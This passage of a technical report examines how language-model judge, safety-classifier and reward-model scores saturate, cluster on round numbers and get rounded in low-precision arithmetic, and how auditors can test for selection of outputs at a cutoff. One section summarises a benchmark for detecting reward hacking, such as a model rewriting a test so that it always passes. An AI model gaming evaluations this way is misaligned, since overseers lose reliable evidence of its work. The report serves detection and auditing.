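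The narrower distributions did not generally make the judges more accurate. When the judges scored responses separately on RewardBench, removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points using the mean and 1.4 using the mode. But the smaller models often needed the explanation to name the better response. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench using the mean fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one explanation prompt for each task, so other prompts might give different results.

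In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted models after each token of reasoning and measured the probability of each verdict. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a safe text rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability for texts that the models wrongly flagged also rose steadily as the reasoning progressed.

A fine-tuned safety classifier scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9 when it reasoned first, and gave more moderate scores when it didn't. With the cutoff set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, it flagged 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

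Converting the scores to logits would change neither percentage, because it keeps the texts in the same order. Chegini and colleagues also plotted logits for QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, and found that the logits themselves had longer tails for both safe and unsafe texts when it reasoned. A service that switched reasoning on could therefore get many more scores above 0.99 without anyone selecting outputs, and the increase would look suspicious against a baseline sample from before the switch.

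### Written scores near 0 and 100

Scores that haven't passed through a sigmoid can also crowd at both ends of their range. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect reward hacking, which means satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes.

The benchmark combines eleven public datasets with 92,761 rows. The detector tests used 5,021 cases from six of those datasets. Each case had a task and a model's response, and about half the responses were hacks. Each detector wrote its reasoning and then a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counted as a detection. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, false-positive rates and class sizes.

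| Detector | Accuracy | Clean responses flagged | Hacks missed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.7% | 9.4% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 15% |

Grok's results omit MALT, one of the six datasets, because the API provider withdrew the model before the tests ended.

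Gemini and Qwen gave most clean responses scores near 0 and most hacks scores near 100. GPT-5 Nano's scores for clean responses varied widely, and many reached 50. Gemini wrote its numbers directly, and they were near 0 or 100 mostly because it distinguished hacks from clean responses well, even though its histogram looks more like a saturated classifier's than GPT-5 Nano's does. The reasoning before each number may also have made the scores more extreme.

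Detector accuracy depends on the kind of case. On MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long sessions with tool use, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other data. A baseline sample for long sessions should therefore also consist of long sessions.

Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer YES or NO, and used the normalised probability of YES as its score, which does have a logit. On data from sources left out of training, the fine-tuned model ranked cases better on average, but its average cross-entropy loss rose from 0.55 to 1.37, while its Brier score rose only from 0.180 to 0.190. This suggests that some errors had much larger logits after fine-tuning.

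In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same model to write a probability in a box. When their program couldn't find a readable number, it assigned a score of 0.5. Only 67.5% of the trained model's answers on a test set of 2,046 cases had a readable number, so about 665 cases scored exactly 0.5. If a service used this default with a cutoff of 0.5, the histogram would have a large spike at the cutoff, and converting the scores to logits would leave the spike there, at 0. An auditor should therefore remove default scores before testing for selection.

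### Separated groups and squashed scores

When scores do come from a sigmoid, converting them to logits can show whether they form two separate groups or one broad group that the sigmoid has pushed toward 0 and 1. The table compares two calculated examples with 10,000 scores each. In the first, the logits follow a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, as in the earlier simulation. In the second, they form two equal-sized groups with means of −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.

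| Scale | Interval | One broad group | Two separated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 to 0.1 | 2,320 | 4,821 |
| Probability | 0.45 to 0.55 | 533 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.9 to 1 | 2,320 | 4,821 |
| Logit | −4.5 to −3.5 | 549 | 1,915 |
| Logit | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1,324 | 2 |
| Logit | 3.5 to 4.5 | 549 | 1,915 |

In both examples, the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. In logits, the broad group forms a single hump that peaks in the middle, while the separated groups still form two humps. Almost no scores fall between those two humps, so a test at 0.5 has hardly any scores to use.

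If the logits form two humps, squashing is not the whole explanation, but the humps are not evidence of selection at a cutoff, because safe and unsafe texts may be easy to tell apart, or a judge's explanation may have pushed borderline texts to one side or the other. A single hump can also contain two groups. Two normal groups of equal size and spread form one hump if their means are no more than two standard deviations apart.

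This comparison is weaker for written scores, because they never passed through a sigmoid that converting to logits could undo. If clean responses score 5 or less and hacks score 95 or more, their converted scores are still far apart, below −2.9 and above 2.9. But the conversion spreads out whole numbers near the ends of the scale, so 98 and 99 become 3.9 and 4.6, and 0 and 100 become minus and plus infinity. Equal-width bins on the logit scale can therefore be empty just because no whole-number score converts to a value inside them.

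### Preferred round numbers

Scores that models write out also cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings, and 89% to 97% of ratings were multiples of five. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 in 42% of cases. Gemini gave 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

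The pattern persisted on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 possible values are. The models were rating their own answers, so scores may cluster on different values when a judge grades other people's text.

Suppose a service passes answers that score at least 95, and its judge gives 95 as often as GPT-5.2 did. About 4,200 of 10,000 scores would be exactly 95, all on the passing side, even without any selection. The equal-width bin comparison would show a large excess, and ordinary density tests don't apply to whole-number scores. Spikes at 85 and 90 would suggest a general preference for round numbers, but the best check is to compare the spike at 95 with the one in a baseline sample.

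That baseline needs to come from the same judge and prompt. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured which scores judges prefer by asking them for random numbers. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest scores, while Gemma favoured both the lowest and the highest. Adding the task's description to the prompt changed these preferences considerably. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges instead avoided the ends of the scale.

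A judge's score can also depend on the numerical scale, even when the grading criteria stay the same. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the numbers on the scale lowered one normalised benchmark score by 7.5 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a cutoff of 4 out of 5 is equivalent to 80 out of 100.

When many texts share the same score, some false-positive rates also become impossible to reach. If 3% of safe texts have the top score of 100, any cutoff that flags texts at all will flag at least 3% of the safe ones. This probably explains why QwQ-32B's written scores caught no unsafe texts at a 1% false-positive rate on several of Chegini and colleagues' datasets. Without reasoning, its written scores caught 10.0% of unsafe texts on average, compared with 30.6% for its token probabilities.

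### What expected scores recover

If the developer has saved the token probabilities, an analyst can replace a written score with an expected score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, do this for two-digit confidence ratings by averaging each digit separately:

Expected score = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d).

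Suppose a model writes 95, with a probability of 0.8 for a first digit of 9 and 0.2 for an 8, and a probability of 1 for the 5 after the 9. The formula gives an expected score of 88 + 5, or 93. This is approximate because the API gives probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit the model wrote. If the model would always have followed an 8 with a 0, the true average is 92. The formula also can't represent a score of 100.

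On four datasets, Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 different confidence values, while the expected scores took between 630 and 2,227. The extra values allowed finer cutoffs. To reach 98% accuracy on one dataset, Merdjanovska and colleagues had to discard the least confident 39.7% of answers when they used the written values, but only 28.1% when they used the expected scores.

Expected scores can still cluster around round numbers. If a model gives 95 a probability of 0.99 and 90 a probability of 0.01, the expected score is 94.95. When most of the alternatives to 95 are lower, expected scores cluster just below 95, even though the written scores were exactly 95 and passed. An analyst looking for selection at a written cutoff should therefore also examine the written scores, which determined the decisions.

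For single-digit ratings, Ji and colleagues apply a softmax to the raw outputs for the digits 1 to 5 and average the ratings, weighted by the resulting probabilities. Probabilities of 0.4 for a 3 and 0.6 for a 4 give an expected score of 3.6, which would be rounded to 4 if the score had to be a whole number. Different probabilities can give the same average, however. A certain 3 and an even split between 1 and 5 both average 3, but with a cutoff of 4, the chance of passing is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The logit of the chance of passing preserves that difference.

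An expected score adds less information to the written rating when the judge explains its reasoning first. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's separate-scoring test on RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. A narrower distribution usually puts the expected score closer to the written whole number. To recover the uncertainty that the explanation removed, the analyst would have to run the judge several times and average over different explanations.

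## Scores rounded by low-precision arithmetic

Computers store each number with a limited number of bits, so even a score from a smooth sigmoid can take only certain values. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are widely spaced just below 1, where saturated probabilities cluster. Rounding to those values turns a smooth distribution into a set of mass points.

### How far apart the stored values lie

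A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of 2, and the fraction divides that range into equal steps. Bfloat16 has 7 fraction bits, so each range has 128 steps. Between 0.5 and 1, each step is 0.5/128, or about 0.0039.

The largest bfloat16 value below 1 is therefore about 0.9961, and anything above the halfway point, 0.99805, rounds to 1. The logit of that halfway point is ln 511, or 6.24, so every larger logit gives a probability of exactly 1. The last column shows the same calculation for the earlier simulation of 10,000 logits with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

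| Format | Fraction bits | Step between 0.5 and 1 | Logit above which the probability is 1 | Values from 0.99 to 1 | Simulated scores equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0039 | 6.24 | 3 | 188 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.00049 | 8.3 | 21 | 28 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000006 | 17.3 | About 168,000 | 0 |

These limits apply when the software rounds only the final result. If a program rounds 1 + e^(−z) before dividing, the score reaches 1 at a lower logit, about 5.5 in bfloat16 and 16.6 in float32.

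With a cutoff of 0.99, only three bfloat16 scores pass: 0.9922, 0.9961 and 1. The next value down is 0.9883, so the effective cutoff is halfway between 0.9883 and 0.9922, and 618 of the simulated scores pass instead of 628. If the software also rounds the cutoff to bfloat16, the cutoff becomes 0.9883, and 769 pass.

Rounding also distorts histograms. A bin 0.01 wide spans 2.56 steps, so some bins contain two stored values and others three. In the simulation, the bins from 0.97 to 0.98 and from 0.98 to 0.99 hold 260 and 345 scores before rounding, but 201 and 397 afterward. The false excess at a cutoff of 0.98 grows from 3.4 to 8.0 standard errors, while the excess at 0.99 shrinks from 9.1 to 6.9. An analyst can avoid this distortion by giving every bin the same number of stored values.

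The steps are far finer near 0, because each range is half as wide as the one above it and still has 128 steps. More than 15,000 bfloat16 values lie between 0 and 0.01. A logit of −9 gives a probability of 0.000123, which bfloat16 stores to within 0.4%, whereas the probability for a logit of 9 rounds to exactly 1. So although blocking when P(unsafe) is above 0.01 is almost the same rule as releasing when P(safe) is above 0.99, a service that logs P(unsafe) keeps detail that it would lose by logging P(safe).

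### Ties in retrieval scores

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this rounding produces ties in five models that score how relevant a document is to a search query. Three are rerankers, which read the query and document together and apply a sigmoid or softmax. The other two multiply a query vector by a document vector, without squashing the result.

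The main tests used MIRACLReranking, which has 717 queries with 100 candidate documents each, and AskUbuntuDupQuestions, which has 375 queries with 20 candidate questions each. When documents tie, the software orders them arbitrarily, which can change the model's measured quality. Yang and colleagues calculated the best and worst results any ordering of the ties could give. The table shows the gap between them, in percentage points, for nDCG@10 on MIRACL and MAP@3 on AskUbuntu. Both are standard measures of how near the top the relevant items are ranked.

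| Model | Last step | MIRACL: all bfloat16 | MIRACL: last step in float32 | AskUbuntu: all bfloat16 | AskUbuntu: last step in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Softmax | 25.59 | 1.13 | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Sigmoid | 3.90 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| gte-multilingual-reranker-base | Sigmoid | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Product | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
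| multilingual-e5-large | Product | 4.62 | 0.00 | 3.54 | 0.00 |

The fix is one line of code that converts the model's raw outputs to float32 before the last step. The rest of the model still runs in bfloat16.

Ties were common enough to reverse the ranking of Qwen3-Reranker and the gte model on MIRACL. When tied items kept their stored order, Qwen3-Reranker scored 75.04 and gte 74.48. Averaged over all orderings of the tied items, Qwen3-Reranker scored 68.38 and gte 74.22. When both models ran entirely in float32, gte also led, by 74.14 to 73.53. Yang and colleagues think the stored order inflated the models' scores because the datasets tend to list relevant items first.

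They also counted distinct scores for Qwen3-Reranker on ten more English datasets, with 1,000 candidates per query. The ten highest-scoring documents had an average of 9.22 distinct scores in bfloat16, 9.75 with the last step in float32, and 9.99 with everything in float32. The float32 last step therefore recovered about 70% of the distinct values lost at the top of the list. Among all 1,000 documents, the averages were 444, 484 and 999, so the same step recovered only about 7% of the lost values. Most of the ties lower in the ranking must have been present in the model's raw outputs.

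These are search scores, and the study tested no safety classifiers. But a guard model that applies a softmax to "safe" and "unsafe" in bfloat16 does the same arithmetic as Qwen3-Reranker. The study's tie rate doesn't apply to guard models, because the rate depends on how many logits are large. Ties also have a different effect at a fixed cutoff, where tied outputs all pass or all fail.

Yang and colleagues considered ranking documents by raw logits instead, but rejected the idea because of a proof and did not test it experimentally. They argue that different 16-bit logits always give different float32 probabilities, except very close to zero. Their proof relies on the sigmoid's slope never exceeding 1/4, which limits how far apart two probabilities can be. Ruling out ties requires a minimum distance between them, and saturation removes any such minimum. Logits of 18 and 19 both give exactly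 1 in float32, and bfloat16 logits can start to share float32 probabilities at around 14. The claim does hold for the logits in the paper's printed example, the largest of which is about 7.6.

### Logits have steps too

Bfloat16 logits are 0.031 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. Converting them to float32 doesn't restore the lost digits, but the steps are still much finer than those of saturated probabilities. In the simulation, the density test's suggested bandwidth on the logit scale was about 2 units. That covers about 64 bfloat16 values above the 0.99 cutoff, compared with three in the whole probability range above it.

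A two-label logit can be more coarsely rounded than its size suggests, because it is the difference between two rounded outputs. In Yang and colleagues' printed example, float32 scores of 0.99948066, 0.99933332 and 0.99929035 convert back to logits of 7.5625, 7.3125 and 7.25. These are multiples of 0.0625, the bfloat16 step between 8 and 16. Even a score of 0.5156 converts to a logit of 0.0625. The larger raw output in each pair was probably between 8 and 16, so their difference has the same coarse step. A histogram of such logits with bins 0.1 wide would have one stored value in some bins and two in others, so the counts would alternate.

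Reward models have the same problem even without a sigmoid. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) scored 64 candidate answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The bfloat16 rewards took only 32 to 39 distinct values per problem, although nearly all the answers differed in wording. On 12% to 15% of problems, at least two answers tied for the highest reward.

Rescoring the outputs in a more precise format would break the ties, but it might not reproduce the scores that the service used. Yang and colleagues note that even the number of texts processed together affects low-precision results. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) found in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that two programs running the same bfloat16 model can round intermediate results at different points.

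### Recovering logits from stored probabilities

If a log contains only probabilities, converting them to logits with ln(p/(1−p)) divides by zero when the stored probability is 1. In the simulation, this would affect 188 scores in bfloat16. Software may replace the infinite results with a large finite number, but all 188 would still share one value. Scores just below 1 convert without an error, but the resulting logits are imprecise. A stored 0.9961 converts to a logit of 5.54, but the original logit could have been anywhere from 5.13 to 6.24.

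Float32 probabilities preserve much finer differences between scores. At a logit of 10, neighbouring stored probabilities convert to logits about 0.001 apart. At a logit of 15 the gap is about 0.2, and above 17.3 all probabilities round to 1, so the original logits can't be recovered.

Privacy researchers encountered this problem earlier. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a model's training data included a particular example, often from the model's confidence in the right label. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained many models with and without each example and used normal curves to describe and compare the two sets of results. Converting confidence to a logit makes the normal curve a better fit, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes that conversion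 as a standard choice. The normal curve describes one example's logits across many models, so it provides little information about the logits that one guard model gives to many texts.

To avoid subtracting a number close to 1 from 1, Carlini and colleagues compute the logit from all of the label probabilities:

logit = ln P(right label) − ln(sum of the probabilities of the other labels).

For a guard model with two labels, the logit is ln P(safe) − ln P(unsafe). At a logit of 9, bfloat16 stores P(safe) as 1 and P(unsafe) as about 0.000123, and the formula returns 9 to within about 0.01 because bfloat16 is precise near 0. But the formula needs the logs of both probabilities, and it fails if the software calculated P(unsafe) by subtracting the rounded P(safe) from 1.

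The safest approach is to save the logits before converting them to probabilities, which may require changing a default. *Pooling Models*, a documentation page for the language-model software vLLM, lists softmax as the default for classification outputs but not for reward models. Someone running a classifier in vLLM therefore gets probabilities unless they request a different output.

### Rounding after the model has finished

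Publishing scores to two decimals has a similar effect. A published 0.99 can stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995. In the simulation, 427 scores would appear as 0.99, though 187 of them were below the 0.99 cutoff and 240 were above it. Another 388 would appear as 1.00. An analyst who applied the cutoff to the published scores would therefore count 815 passes, when only 628 outputs had passed. Converting the published scores to logits would not separate the 187 failing outputs from the 240 passing ones.

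Some developers group scores on purpose. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers, and that a language model trained on those scores learns to exploit the differences. When scoring answers to a question that asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

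The method scores each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. It then estimates the probability that two answers' rewards differ by less than a chosen amount. Answers go into the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Finally, the method ranks the groups by average reward and replaces each answer's reward with its group's rank, a whole number.

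With the grouping, one reward model, GRM, treated 78.5% of equally good pairs as ties, up from 41.4%. But it ranked good answers above bad ones in only 82.6% of cases, down from 97.0%. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained a language model with the grouped rewards, its test results improved by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and got clearly worse in none. In one of the other 14, though, a failed run lowered the average mathematics score from 51.6 to 33.4.

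Grouped rewards are a poor basis for a test at a cutoff. Every score is a mass point, and an answer's score depends on the other answers in its batch, so the same answer can get a 3 in one batch and a 2 in another. An analyst needs the raw rewards from before grouping. The grouping itself should not create a jump in those rewards, because it happens after scoring. Training on the groups could push later answers across a boundary between groups, but the boundaries move from batch to batch, so a jump at one fixed reward is unlikely.

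### Reward models with rounded weights

Developers can also round the model's weights, usually to 4 bits, so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. This rounding, called quantisation, shifts scores as well as limiting their precision. Shewale and colleagues tested four ways of quantising eight reward models. On 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, they counted how often the quantised model preferred a different answer from the bfloat16 original. The table gives the results for six of the models and two of the methods, NF4 and simple rounding.

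| Reward model | NF4: change in accuracy (points) | NF4: decisions changed | Simple rounding: change in accuracy (points) | Simple rounding: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −2.08 | 6.8% | −4.96 | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.03 | 4.0% | −1.54 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.97 | 3.6% | −3.32 | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.90 | 2.4% | −0.34 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.44 | 1.2% | −0.60 | 2.3% |
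| Qwen3-8B | −0.20 | 1.2% | −0.74 | 1.6% |

Quantizing the Llama-3.2-1B model to NF4 barely changed its accuracy but changed 119 of its decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

Most of the changed decisions had small margins. Shewale and colleagues treat quantisation as random noise with standard deviation σ added to the margin m. The probability that a decision changes is Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A margin of σ has a 16% chance of changing sign, and a margin of 2σ has a 2% chance. In all 30 combinations of reward model and method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ.

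For the Llama-3.2-1B model with NF4, σ was 0.75, so nearly all changes were in pairs with a preference probability between 0.18 and 0.82. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations. It predicted too few for some language-model judges, which also changed decisions with large margins. One judge changed 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%.

These changes happened at a margin of 0, but the same noise should also move pairs across other cutoffs, such as the 2.2 margin in the earlier filtering example. If a developer selected pairs with a quantised model and an analyst rescored them with the original, a sharp jump at the cutoff would spread over a unit of margin or more.

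Simple rounding also shrank the smallest model's margins by about 41% on a set of deliberately misleading answers. On average, an original margin of 3.7 became about 2.2, which lowered the preference probability from 0.98 to 0.90. The quantised model's scores would therefore cluster less near 1, much as they would after temperature scaling.

The effect on the final output depends on how developers use the scores. When the Llama-3.2-1B model chose the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, NF4 changed the choice on 50.3% of problems, or 34.5% not counting ties. But the final answer changed on only 4.5% of problems.

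### Tests for scores with few distinct values

A density test checks whether the density of scores approaches the same limit from both sides of the cutoff, but scores rounded to discrete values have no such limits. Around a cutoff of 0.99, the nearest bfloat16 values are 0.0017 below and 0.0022 above, so a narrow enough window contains no scores. A window reaching 0.002 in each direction contains 151 simulated scores below the cutoff and none above. Software can fit a curve over a wider window, but the result then depends on where the stored values fall.

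In the second volume of their practical introduction, Cattaneo and colleagues recommend first counting the scores, the distinct values, and the scores at each value. If there are few distinct values, they regard curve fitting as exploratory unless the researcher is willing to assume a particular shape. The usual methods may still be a reasonable approximation when there are many, as in their example of student grades recorded in steps of 0.01. The same distinction applies to bfloat16 scores, since logits have dozens of values near the cutoff and probabilities have few. It also applies to ties like those in the deferral data and to the mass points that recalibration creates.

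The coin-flip test used for the equal-width bin comparison can also be used on rounded scores. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review, notes that the test works for discrete scores and gives an exact p-value, provided that the assumed probability of falling above the cutoff is right. For rounded scores, an analyst should compare equal numbers of stored values on each side, not equal widths. Saturation can still make scores more likely to fall on one side, in which case a probability of one half is wrong. In the simulation, the stored value just below 0.99 holds 151 scores and the one just above holds 183, a difference of 1.8 standard errors. With 100,000 scores, the difference would be 5.6 standard errors.

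The economist Brigham Frandsen proposed a test in 2017 that allows for this slope. It uses the counts at the first passing value and the values on either side of it. If the counts follow a straight line, the middle count is a third of the total. The analyst chooses a constant, k, that limits how far the middle count may differ from the average of its neighbours, so k = 0.1 allows a difference of 10%. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019), a study of blood donors, suggests that this test may be preferable to McCrary's when a score has only a moderate number of values.

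At 0.99, the three simulated counts are 151, 183 and 247. The middle count is 8% below the average of the other two, a gap that chance could easily produce with 10,000 scores. With 100,000 scores, the test would falsely detect a shortage if k were 0, but not if k were 0.1.

The same test gives a false result at a cutoff of 0.995. The three values are 0.9922, 0.9961 and 1, with counts of 183, 247 and 188. The middle count is 33% above the average of its neighbours, which with k = 0 is a false excess of 3.5 standard errors. The count at 1 is low because only probabilities above 0.998 round to 1, an interval half as wide as the one that rounds to 0.9961. An analyst should therefore avoid using the last stored value as one of the three.

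*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) proposes a different test that doesn't require k. The test divides the scores on each side of the cutoff into nine groups with fixed shares, from 30.1% nearest the cutoff to 4.6% farthest away, and checks whether the group boundaries are equally far from the cutoff on both sides. The shares come from Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many real datasets.

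This test checks for symmetry, but saturated probabilities are asymmetric even when nobody has selected them. It also needs eight boundaries on the side above 0.99, where there are only three stored values. An analyst with a baseline sample in the same format can instead compare the share of scores at each stored value in the two samples. This comparison doesn't require symmetry or a choice of k.

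## Selection at a cutoff in simulated scores and clinical trials

In the earlier simulations, saturation alone made some scores look suspicious, even though no outputs had been selected. Adding selection to the same scores shows how its effects differ from those of saturation. The figures for simulated scores are again expected values calculated for this report.

### Redrawing answers that fail

Suppose a service draws an answer, scores it, and draws a second answer if the first scores below 0.99. It keeps the second answer whatever its score. The scores' logits are independent and come from the same normal distribution as before, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

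Let F be the share of draws that score below the cutoff, about 0.937, and g(z) the density of their logits. A passing answer can enter the final sample as a first draw, which contributes g(z), or as a second draw after a failure, which contributes F·g(z). A failing answer can enter only as a second draw. The final density is therefore

(1 + F)·g(z) above the cutoff, and F·g(z) below it.

The density jumps by a factor of (1 + F)/F, or about 2.07. The factor is the same in probabilities.

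The table also includes best-of-two sampling, in which the service draws two answers to every prompt and keeps the one with the higher score.

| | One draw | Redraw after a failure | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0.98 to 0.99 | 345 | 323 | 635 |
| Scores from 0.99 to 1 | 628 | 1,217 | 1,217 |
| Ratio, upper to lower | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Logits in the 0.2 below the cutoff | 87 | 81 | 162 |
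| Logits in the 0.2 above the cutoff | 78 | 151 | 147 |
| Ratio, upper to lower | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Jump in the density | None | 2.07 | None |

Redrawing failures and best-of-two sampling pass exactly the same number of answers, because in both cases a prompt ends with a passing answer if either draw would pass. But best-of-two sampling multiplies the density at each logit by twice the share of draws below that logit, a factor that changes smoothly. It raises scores everywhere without using the cutoff, so it isn't optimisation at the cutoff.

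The ratio of 3.8 in probabilities can also arise without selection. A more saturated classifier, whose logits have a standard deviation of 4.5, gives the same ratio with one draw per prompt. The two cases are easy to tell apart in logits, where the ratio is 1.9 with selection and 0.96 without it.

*Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) describes a close parallel, an exam that students may retake only if they fail. No student can control the second mark precisely, but the density of final marks still jumps at the pass mark. In the simulation, the second draws spread smoothly across the cutoff, and the jump comes from the first draws, which are kept only if they pass.

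Allowing more attempts makes the jump larger. If the service allows up to four draws and stops at the first pass, the factor is 4.4. The factor is always at least the number of draws allowed, even if some prompts are harder than others.

If a log recorded one answer per prompt and then lost 52% of the failing answers, regardless of their exact scores, the remaining scores would have exactly the same distribution as the redrawn sample. Comparing the number of prompts with the number of logged answers would distinguish the two. Rewriting near misses until they barely pass would instead produce a spike just above the cutoff and a dip just below it.

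### Dividing by a baseline sample

A baseline sample lets an analyst cancel the squashing without choosing a scale. Write g_s and g_b for the logit densities of the suspect and baseline samples, and f_s and f_b for the corresponding densities of the probabilities. Converting to probabilities divides both logit densities by p(1−p), so

f_s(p)/f_b(p) = g_s(z)/g_b(z).

This is true at every score. It is also true of counts, because an interval of probabilities contains the same scores as the matching interval of logits.

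In the redrawing example, the suspect sample has 0.94 times as many scores as the baseline between 0.98 and 0.99, and 1.94 times as many above 0.99. Dividing 1.94 by 0.94 gives the jump of 2.07. The wide bins cause no error here because the redrawing changes the density by a constant factor on each side of the cutoff. With 10,000 scores in each sample, the logarithm of the jump is 7.9 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.5 for bins 0.2 logits wide.

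But a changed ratio is evidence about the cutoff only if the ratio jumps there. Suppose the suspect answers come from a better language model that adds 1 to the average logit, and nobody selects among them. About 1,154 answers pass instead of 628. The suspect sample has 1.51 times as many scores as the baseline between 0.98 and 0.99 and 1.84 times as many above 0.99, which gives a false excess of 2.3 standard errors. With the narrower logit bins, the two ratios are 1.56 and 1.59. The ratio of the densities rises smoothly through the cutoff, and the wide bins make this rise look like a jump.

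The comparison therefore works best when both samples use the same prompts, answered by the same language model with the same settings. Both samples also need the same scorer, with the same recalibration if there is any, or the squashing won't cancel out.

The scores and the baseline must also use the same number format. Comparing simulated scores stored in bfloat16 with an unrounded baseline would produce a false rise of about 49% at 0.98, or 3.3 standard errors.

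A service that redraws answers could provide a good baseline by logging every first draw. The log would also be more direct evidence than any score density, because an auditor could count how often the service redrew after a failure and after a pass.

Without a baseline sample, an analyst must estimate the baseline from the suspect scores. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models the density as a continuous baseline multiplied by a step at the cutoff. It fits both parts together, using a flexible family of curves for the baseline near the cutoff. It also estimates how much a sloping baseline biases the comparison of equal-width bins. The bias in the log ratio is roughly the width of one window times the baseline's relative slope. For the simulation's logit windows, which are 0.2 wide, this gives −0.10, which explains the ratio of 0.9 without selection.

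Their method also estimates how the jump varies with other features of the data. In votes on proposals by managers of US companies, the jump at the majority threshold was larger when an influential advisory firm opposed the proposal. An auditor could similarly test whether a jump in classifier scores is larger for prompts on which failures are more damaging to the developer.

### Why researchers test z-scores in clinical trials

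A p-value is a squashed statistic as well. For a two-sided test with a z-score of size z, it is

p = 2(1 − Φ(z)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96. Converting z-scores to p-values multiplies their density by about 8.6 at that threshold and by about 280 at p = 0.001. If z-scores were spread evenly around 1.96, there would be 18% more p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 than between 0.05 and 0.06, even without any selection.

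In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for selection at this threshold in ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry. P-hacking means searching through analyses until one gives a significant result. Their data contain 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials. Phase II trials typically test a drug on a small group of patients, while phase III trials test it on a larger group and are central to approval decisions.

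The analysis converts the p-values to z-scores because the density of p-values is "highly nonlinear" near 0.05, while the density of z-scores is close to a straight line. Researchers reported 30.8% of the p-values only as below 0.001 or 0.0001. This has the same effect as clipping, and the conversion can't undo it, so the density tests use only p-values that were reported exactly.

Colgate-Palmolive reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, probably meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues removed the company's trials because they would have put a large spike at a z-score of 1.96. Like a default score that falls on a classifier's cutoff, this spike would have looked like manipulation, whether the results were plotted as p-values or z-scores.

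They used the running-share density test described earlier. The ten largest sponsors are the companies with the highest revenues in 2018.

| Sponsor | Phase II: exact p-values | Phase II: result of density test (p) | Phase III: exact p-values | Phase III: result of density test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,953 | 0.09 | 3,664 | 0.00 |
| Outside industry | 1,171 | 0.23 | 720 | 0.35 |
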